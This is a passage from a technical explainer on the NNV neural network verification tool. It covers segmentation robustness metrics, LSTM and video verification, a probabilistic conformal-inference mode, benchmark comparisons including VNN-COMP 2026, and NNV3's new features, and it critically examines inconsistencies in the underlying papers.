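For version 2.0, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran approx-star on N2,0, N4,4 and N8,0, with five inputs per network, lengths of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps, and the same perturbation of ±0.01. Of the 20 cases per network, NNV proved 19, 19 and 18 respectively. The earlier experiment used 25 inputs with the same networks and lengths, and approx-star proved 97, 96 and 76 of the 100 cases per network. The smaller test therefore makes N8,0 look considerably easier to verify than the earlier experiment did.

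### A verdict for every pixel

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to each pixel of an image. It usually has an encoder, which shrinks the image with convolution and pooling while extracting features, and a decoder, which enlarges the result to full size so that each pixel gets its own class scores.

An image classifier has one label to check, while a segmentation network for a 128 × 128 image with 11 classes has 180,224 output values (NNV, *Semantic Segmentation*). A single result for the whole image would not distinguish one changed pixel at the edge of a lane from a missing pedestrian, which matters far more, so NNV reports a result for each pixel. A pixel is robust if its correct class has the highest score for every image in the input set.

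Tran and colleagues summarised these verdicts with three measures in their 2021 paper on relaxed reachability. Pal, Lee and Johnson, in *Benchmark*, restate the definitions:

- The robustness value is the percentage of all pixels that are provably robust.
- Sensitivity is the number of pixels that are not robust or unknown, divided by the number of attacked pixels. A sensitivity of 3 means that each attacked pixel costs three pixels their proof, on average.
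- Robust intersection over union (IoU) compares the verified segmentation with the correct one. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that have the class in both images by the number that have it in at least one, and then averages over the classes.

If digits cover 5% of an image and the rest is background, a network can fail on every digit pixel and still have a robustness value of 95%. IoU avoids this problem by giving each class equal weight, however few pixels it covers.

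The tests use what Tran and colleagues call an unknown-bounded adversarial attack. It adds a multiple of a fixed noise image n to the original image x:

x′ = x + εn,  1 − Δ ≤ ε ≤ 1

In the darkening attack that Pal and colleagues use, n is −1 at every pixel brighter than 150 on a scale of 0 to 255, and zero elsewhere. A brightening attack raises pixel values. Since one coefficient ε scales the whole noise image, the attacked pixels change together, and the input set is an ImageStar with a single basis image. This set is much smaller than one in which each pixel varies independently. It contains the original image only if Δ is at least 1. For smaller Δ, it contains only images close to the fully attacked one.

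### One M2NIST image

The NNV 2.0 paper tests two segmentation networks on one image from M2NIST, a dataset of 64 × 84 pixel images that each contain up to three handwritten digits. One network uses dilated convolutions and the other transposed convolutions. The attack brightens randomly chosen pixels.

| | Dilated | Transposed |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness value | 97.2% | 98.14% |
| Sensitivity | 3.04 | 2 |
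| Robust IoU | 57.8% | 72.8% |
| Time | 54.52 s | 7.15 s |

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give the number of attacked pixels as 150, but their other figures imply 50. The image has 5,376 pixels, so a robustness value of 98.14% leaves 100 pixels not proven robust. A sensitivity of 2 means that 50 pixels were attacked, and the dilated network's figures lead to the same number. With 150 attacked pixels, the sensitivity would be about 0.67 instead of 2, and the dilated network's would be about 1.

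The IoU values are much lower than the robustness values. The verified output of the dilated network is missing the classes "two" and "nine", which are both in the target image. Even if they covered only a few pixels, losing a whole class sharply lowers the average IoU. Part of the gap may also be ordinary inaccuracy, since the M2NIST networks that Pal and colleagues reused from the 2021 paper have an average IoU of only 62% to 75% without any attack.

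The test on a single image shows that NNV can propagate a set through both kinds of decoder and reach a verdict on most pixels in under a minute, but it is too little evidence to conclude that transposed networks are generally faster to verify or more robust. The paper also omits the size of the brightening, so readers can't tell from the percentages how strong an attack the networks can withstand.

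### LSTMs, variable lengths and video

The recurrent networks above have a simple memory that tends to lose information from early steps. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks add a second state, the cell state c, and gates that control what it keeps:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ,  hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1, and g is the new information. These products are a problem for star sets because they may not be linear in the weights. For example, if f = 0.5 + 0.2α and c = 2 + β, with the weights α and β in [−1, 1], then fc = 1 + 0.4α + 0.5β + 0.2αβ, and the last term is not linear. A sound method therefore generally has to enclose the product in a larger star.

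In *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, Pal and Johnson (2023) extended NNV to LSTMs by defining the product of two stars as another star. As printed, however, the product star's basis vectors have twice as many entries as its centre, and the definition has no term for αβ, so it does not establish that the analysis is sound.

The results are another reason to read the paper cautiously, as an early experiment with LSTMs. The researchers used recordings of Japanese vowels with 12 features per time step and perturbed either one feature or all 12 throughout each sequence, by 50% to 90% of the mean value. With all 12 perturbed, the share of sequences reported robust for the LSTM classifier fell from 74.86% at the smallest perturbation to 8.38% at the largest. With only one feature perturbed, the share at the smallest perturbation was lower, at 68.21%. A sequence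 that withstands changes to all 12 features must also withstand the same change to one of them, so these figures can be right only if the perturbations differed in size between the two tests.

Variable-length sequences need less new theory. A sensor log, for example, may have 20 to 30 steps. According to the 3.0 summary in NNV's documentation, NNV can compute the reachable set for each length and take the union. A property holds for every allowed length if none of these sets touches the unsafe region. VeriVITAL lists a 2023 conference paper on the method, which is now part of NNV3.

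For video, NNV3 adds the VolumeStar, which extends the ImageStar's height, width and colour channels with a fourth dimension for frames. Its centre and basis vectors are whole clips. NNV can pass a VolumeStar through three-dimensional convolutions, whose filters slide across time as well as space. The same representation works for medical scans made of many slices.

Tumlin and colleagues tested it on ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits, whose pixels could vary by 1, 2 or 3 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. NNV verified seven clips at each perturbation size, in 35 to 38 seconds on average, and returned "unknown" for the other three. This was the first reachability-based robustness proof for a video classifier with three-dimensional convolutions. The clips are tiny, though, and each additional frame makes the basis larger. NNV also verified as many clips at 3 steps as at 1, so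 the largest perturbation the seven clips can withstand remains unknown.

### The probabilistic mode

For large segmentation networks and object detectors, even relax-star can be too slow. NNV3 offers a probabilistic mode for these cases, which Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues developed in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It only needs to run the network on sample inputs, so the network's architecture does not matter. The method has four steps:

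1. The user specifies the input set and a probability distribution for drawing inputs from it.
2. NNV runs the network on some of these inputs and trains a surrogate, a simpler linear or ReLU model that imitates the network.
3. NNV draws a fresh batch of inputs, the calibration set, and measures how far the surrogate's output is from the network's on each one. It sorts these errors and takes one at or near the top as its error bound.
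4. NNV computes the surrogate's reachable set as a star and inflates it by the error bound.

The inflated set is a star, so NNV can check it against an unsafe region as usual. A poor surrogate makes the set larger but does not invalidate the guarantee, because the calibration step measures the surrogate's errors whatever their size. This technique, conformal inference, requires only that the calibration inputs and later inputs come independently from the same distribution.

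The guarantee has two levels, coverage and confidence, and both are 99.9% in Tumlin and colleagues' test. Coverage means a new input from the chosen distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set. Confidence means the procedure has at least a 99.9% chance of drawing a calibration set for which this coverage holds.

The calibration set in that test had 9,230 inputs, and a short calculation shows where such a number can come from. Suppose NNV uses the second-largest error as its bound. Coverage then falls short only if at most one calibration input has an error in the top 0.1% of the distribution. The chance of that is

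0.999⁹²³⁰ + 9230 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹²²⁹ ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0009 = 0.001

which is exactly the permitted risk. With one input fewer, the chance would be slightly above 0.001.

The mode is not sound, so a "verified" result limits how often failures occur but does not rule them out, as it would in the sound mode. Up to one input in a thousand may produce an output outside the set, and that output may be unsafe. This matters most for adversarial attacks, because an attacker searches for the rare bad input instead of drawing one at random. The result also depends on the input distribution, so a guarantee for uniformly random noise does not carry over to rain, glare or a faulty sensor.

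Plain testing can give an equally strong guarantee for a single property fixed in advance. If 6,905 independent random inputs produce no violation, we can be 99.9% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. But computing a set also lets the user check many properties against it, including ones chosen afterwards, or pass it to another component.

Tumlin and colleagues tried the mode on TinyYOLO, a small object detector from the 2023 verification competition. They chose three of the benchmark's 72 properties at random and drew 9,230 calibration inputs for each. NNV verified all three at the stated coverage and confidence, taking 111 to 132 seconds each on a GPU. This shows that the mode can work on a network of this kind, but three properties are too few to estimate how often it succeeds.

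A set is more useful for segmentation, because a single set can be used to check thousands of pixels. Hashemi and colleagues project the set onto each pixel's class scores. A pixel labelled "sky" is robust if its lowest possible score for "sky" is above its highest possible score for every other class. Since all the pixel verdicts come from the same set, they hold jointly with the same coverage and confidence, and the risk of error does not add up across pixels.

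Probabilistic methods tend to become too conservative as the number of outputs grows, because one error bound has to cover every output. The main aim of Hashemi and colleagues' work is to reduce this conservatism. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies conformal inference to street scenes from the CamVid and Cityscapes datasets, retinal scans and lung X-rays, and reports much less conservative results than existing methods for segmentation. Tumlin and colleagues describe the approach as less conservative than even exact methods. That comparison is misleading, because an exact reachable set contains only outputs that the network can produce, and a probabilistic set can be smaller only by leaving some of them out.

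## NNV compared with other tools, from 2023 to NNV3

Few tools can analyse a neural ODE or a segmentation network, but about a dozen compete with NNV on ordinary feedforward and convolutional networks. On those networks, how well NNV does depends a good deal on which tool it is compared with.

### MathWorks' product in 2023

MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, offers its own add-on for verifying neural networks. For the NNV 2.0 paper, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran NNV and this add-on on two properties of the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, 90 cases in total. Each property describes a range of encounters in which the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The last two columns give the average time per case in seconds.

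| Method | Verified | Violated | Settled | Time, property 3 | Time, property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathWorks | 12 | 4 | 18% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| exact-star | 84 | 6 | 100% | 521.9 | 89.9 |
| approx-star | 61 | 6 | 74% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| relax-star, 25% of LPs skipped | 14 | 6 | 22% | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| relax-star, 50% | 3 | 4 | 8% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| relax-star, 75% | 2 | 0 | 2% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| relax-star, 100% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

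Exact-star settled all the cases but needed almost nine minutes per case on property 3, even with eight processor cores. Approx-star settled four times as many cases as MathWorks' product and took four to five times as long, though still well under a second.

Relax-star is a poor trade-off on these networks. Skipping a quarter of the LPs loses 47 of approx-star's 67 results and saves at most 3% of the time. The saving is probably small because looser bounds make more neurons in later layers appear to cross zero, and each of those needs its own LPs. Relax-star also loses the violated cases. An over-approximate method can prove a violation if its whole set lies inside the unsafe region, but that becomes less likely as the set grows.

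Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also compared approx-star with MathWorks' product on 90 properties from three other benchmarks. On 50 properties of controllers trained by reinforcement learning, NNV settled 46 and MathWorks' product 31. Neither tool settled any of the ten properties of two-level lattice networks, a kind of ReLU network. On OVAL21, a set of image classifiers that MathWorks' product could not handle, NNV settled 11 of 30 properties and took more than two minutes on average.

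The paper reports all these results as SAT or UNSAT, but the two labels seem to swap meanings between its tables. In the ACAS Xu table, SAT must mean violated, because a 2026 rerun also found three violations for each property. In the other table, SAT seems to mean verified and UNSAT violated, because NNV's reinforcement-learning results are 32 SAT and 14 UNSAT, and the rerun found 32 verified and 14 violated. MathWorks' counts, 20 and 11, match in the same way. If this inference is right, the 11 UNSAT cases on OVAL21 are counterexamples, and NNV proved nothing on that benchmark.

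### The 2026 rerun

Tumlin and colleagues repeated the comparison for the NNV3 paper, using MATLAB R2025b. NNV ran approx-star on every benchmark except the last, where it ran relax-star and skipped half the LPs. The Collins RUL networks predict the remaining useful life of aircraft parts. MNIST-ResNet-8 is a small digit classifier with residual connections, which let data bypass some layers. Its row covers 25 images at each of four perturbation sizes.

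| Benchmark (cases) | MathWorks: verified / violated | NNV: verified / violated | MathWorks: time (s) | NNV: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (40) | 0 / 4 | 19 / 6 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.69–0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning (50) | 20 / 11 | 32 / 14 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| OVAL21 (30) | 0 / 9 | 0 / 10 | 0.28 | 33.5 |
| Collins RUL (62) | 10 / 47 | 10 / 47 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| MNIST-ResNet-8 (100) | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 10.3–10.4 | 6.1–34.9 |

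The wide gap on ACAS Xu was measured with MathWorks' less precise method, which computes a separate interval for each output. Its library also offers DeepPoly, which is more precise, but the DeepPoly function can only check whether one label keeps the highest score, so it could not be used for ACAS Xu. On MNIST-ResNet-8, where DeepPoly could be used, both tools verified every image, so the test was too easy to show which is more precise. NNV slowed down as the perturbation grew, while MathWorks' time hardly changed.

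Relax-star did better on the reinforcement-learning controllers than on ACAS Xu. When it skipped half the LPs, it settled as many cases as approx-star and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.14.

Exact-star settled all 90 ACAS Xu cases in 2023 but timed out on 17 of the 40 in 2026, when the limit was 900 seconds. These timeouts are hard to reconcile with the earlier times. The 45 cases of property 4 averaged 90 seconds in 2023, so at most four of them can have taken longer than 900 seconds, yet eight of 20 did so in the rerun. Tumlin and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they may have used fewer processor cores.

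The Collins RUL counts are also doubtful. In the 2026 verification competition, NNV and six other tools each verified 45 of that benchmark's 62 properties and found counterexamples to the other 17. The rerun may have used properties generated with a different random seed, but that seems unlikely to explain a rise from 17 violations to 47.

### VNN-COMP 2026

The yearly VNN-COMP competition is a much harder test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and results. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A correct verdict, whether verified or violated, earns 10 points, and an incorrect one loses 150. Timeouts and "unknown" results earn nothing, and tools get no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, the best tool then scores 100 and the others score in proportion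 to their points, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

The regular track has the 24 benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for. NNV came fifth of 13 tools. The table shows how many of the 3,373 instances each of the top eight tools settled.

| Tool | Score | Verified | Violated | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
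| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |

NNV also came fourth of the six tools that scored in the extended track, which has six less popular benchmarks. It had placed fifth in both previous years, among eight tools in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*) and among seven in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

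Nearly half of the 1,991 instances NNV settled, 899, come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each. NNV settled every instance of two benchmarks, one of them Collins RUL. But it settled only 31 of 194 instances on networks for database and video-streaming software, and none on five benchmarks, including those for vision transformers and the large image classifier VGG16.

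### Why the GPU tools lead

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. Bound propagation gives each neuron a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound, then substitutes backwards through the layers until the output's bounds depend only on the input. In the earlier example of |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1], the upper bounds are the top edges of approx-star's triangles, so bound propagation finds the same upper limit of 1 on the output without solving an LP.

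For a neuron whose input range crosses zero, any line λx with λ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU, so the slope λ must be chosen. Setting λ = 1 for the first neuron and λ = 0 for the second bounds the output below by x, which can be as low as −1, while λ = 0 for both gives a bound of 0, the true minimum. α,β-CROWN improves these slopes step by step, using the gradient of the final bound.

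If the bounds are still too loose, the tool branches by splitting the problem in two, either at a neuron's zero point or by dividing the input range. It then bounds each half again, discards every half it can prove safe, and splits only the rest. Since the work consists mostly of matrix multiplications, a GPU can process many subproblems at once.

NNV also splits when it uses exact-star, but it splits at every neuron that crosses zero, even if that neuron doesn't affect the property. Its LPs run on the CPU. According to the team's description of its 2026 entry, only the probabilistic mode uses the GPU.

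An outside test suggests that NNV's problem on ReLU networks is this refinement, not its first estimate. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* compares the output ranges that several tools compute for ACAS Xu in a single pass, without branching. NNV's ranges were about 11% narrower than those of α-CROWN, the bound-propagation part of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. CORA's were at least 15 times as wide as NNV's. Yet in the competition α,β-CROWN settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances and CORA settled 184, while NNV settled 177. A tool evidently settles more instances if it can recompute rough bounds thousands of times than if it computes one careful estimate.

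The tool nnenum also uses star sets and runs only on a CPU, but it tries several levels of approximation before splitting. It proved all 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, nine more than NNV, so using star sets does not explain NNV's lower count. Overall, nnenum finished 11th because it supports fewer networks and gave 58 incorrect results.

NNV's first estimate is also weaker on tanh networks. In the same paper's test on random networks, described earlier, NNV's ranges were up to about twice as wide as those from the paper's own method, and the gap generally grew with the width of the layers. α-CROWN's ranges were between 24.5% narrower and 26.6% wider than that method's. But random weights may exaggerate the problem. On a trained controller for a fixed-wing aircraft, with two layers of 64 tanh neurons, that method's bounds were only 6.4% tighter than NNV's. The method is also slower, averaging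 378 seconds on the largest random networks, compared with 22 for NNV.

Vibecheck, a newcomer, took second place in the competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes and star sets with a GPU branch-and-bound solver. It scored almost twice as much as NNV, which has been in development since before 2020.

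### How far to trust the ranking

NNV's lack of incorrect results is good evidence, but not proof, that its verdicts are right. The organisers usually don't know the true answer, so they count a "verified" verdict as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported all 200 instances verified, while the next best tool verified 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks.

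The result also depends on how strictly the organisers check counterexamples. In 2025 the organisers, Kaulen and colleagues, scored the tools twice. With an exact check, NNV had no incorrect results. With a tolerance of up to one millionth for rounding errors, 19 of its "verified" verdicts counted as incorrect and it fell to sixth place. For 2026 the organisers dropped the tolerance for any counterexample that would penalise another tool.

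Some of NNV's verdicts may be only probabilistic. The team used its conformal-inference mode for some larger networks, and a "verified" from that mode earns the same 10 points as a proof. Ladner and colleagues do not identify these instances, but they may include some from the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image classifiers. NNV verified 93 instances on CIFAR-100 and 80 on TinyImageNet, more than PyRAT on both, although these networks have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. It verified none on a benchmark of fully connected classifiers with about a million parameters or fewer, while α,β-CROWN verified 25. This is only a hint, because the smaller networks also had a shorter time limit, about 30 seconds instead of 100.

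Two of the report's authors, Taylor Johnson and Ben Wooding of Vanderbilt, are also on the NNV team. Other organisers also have tools in the competition, including Vibecheck, CORA and NeuralSAT. Anyone can check the ranking using the published result files and scoring scripts.

The choice of benchmarks is a larger limitation for judging NNV 2.0. None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe contains a neural ODE, a recurrent network or a segmentation network. Several come from control problems, but they combine the controller and the system into a single network instead of running them in a feedback loop, as ARCH-COMP does. The ranking therefore mostly measures what NNV could already do in version 1.0.

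### NNV3: weights, graphs and fairness

Tumlin and colleagues presented NNV3 in September 2026. Like version 2.0, it mostly brings together methods that the group had published separately, this time from prototypes with different interfaces. The developers also added automatic tests that run whenever someone changes the code. This matters more than usual for a verifier, because a bug can lead to a false proof. According to NNV's release notes, the 833 tests exercise 48.6% of the code overall and 88.9% of the part that handles sets.

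Besides VolumeStar for video and the probabilistic mode, there are three main additions. ModelStar deals with uncertain weights. A company may store a network's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which rounds them, and faulty hardware can change them too. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ for the input (1, 3), and each weight may be off by up to 0.1. With errors e₁ and e₂, the output is

(2 + e₁) · 1 + (−1 + e₂) · 3 = −1 + e₁ + 3e₂

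This is linear in the errors, so a star describes it exactly, with a range from −1.4 to −0.6. If the input also varies, or a later layer also has uncertain weights, the errors multiply other variables and NNV has to over-approximate.

Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on a digit classifier with five hidden layers, changing the weights of one layer at a time. For one layer, with errors of up to 0.2% of its weight range, which corresponds to rounding to 8 bits, ModelStar verified 69 of 100 images, while a rival method, Certificated-Robust, verified 13. This is the most favourable setting the paper highlights, but ModelStar did at least as well as both rival methods in every setting. Real 8-bit compression rounds every layer at once, so verifying 69 images this way does not verify them for the compressed network. ModelStar also does not account for rounding during the network's calculations.

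GraphStar handles graph neural networks, whose input is a set of connected nodes, such as the junctions of a power grid. Each layer updates a node's features from those of its neighbours. If the connections are fixed, this step is affine up to the ReLU, so NNV can compute that part exactly for a star. The features of both the nodes and the lines between them can be uncertain. The test used three kinds of graph network that predict voltages in a standard 24-junction grid model, with ten cases for each. NNV checked whether the predicted voltages stayed within their limits when power values varied slightly. Such a proof covers only the predictions, so the real voltages may still leave the safe range if the predictions are wrong. The NNV3 paper does not compare NNV with another tool in this test, but refers to the group's earlier paper on graph networks for a comparison with CORA.

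FairNNV checks two kinds of fairness. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision stays the same when only a sensitive attribute, such as sex, changes. Individual fairness requires this even when the other attributes also vary by up to ε. The score is the percentage of people for whom NNV can prove the property. On the Adult Census dataset, Tumlin and colleagues tested a small network with layers of 16 and 8 neurons and a medium one with a single layer of 50.

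| | Counterfactual | Individual, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: proved fair | 89% | 87% | 69% | 22% |
| Small: time per person | 0.78 s | 0.89 s | 2.17 s | 5.53 s |
| Medium: proved fair | 87% | 86% | 71% | 27% |
| Medium: time per person | 0.72 s | 2.64 s | 21.75 s | 98.70 s |

For an attribute with two values, counterfactual fairness can be checked without sets by running the network twice, so FairNNV is mainly useful for individual fairness. The individual fairness score falls steeply, and it does not distinguish unfair decisions from ones where NNV's result was inconclusive. Even a network with a high score can ignore sex and still discriminate through an attribute that correlates with it, such as occupation. Tumlin and colleagues did not compare FairNNV with other fairness tools because most of those check fairness between groups, which FairNNV does not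 yet support.

### n2v and transformers

The same team entered a second tool, n2v, in the 2026 competition, where it came eighth. n2v is a rewrite of NNV in Python, so it needs no MATLAB licence and works directly with PyTorch, the most common library for building neural networks. It proved only 632 properties against NNV's 1,028, and it proved fewer than NNV on most benchmarks. It found more counterexamples, 1,045 against 963, including 32 against 12 on the CIFAR-100 classifiers. This is probably because n2v searches by following the network's gradients towards a violation, while NNV samples inputs.

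Vision transformers are an exception. n2v verified 20 of the 200 instances and NNV verified none. The home page of NNV's documentation lists vision transformers among the supported architectures, but Tumlin and colleagues write in the NNV3 paper that the tool does not yet handle attention, the core operation of every transformer, and that work on it has started. The competition result is consistent with the paper, so the documentation's list is unreliable on transformers.
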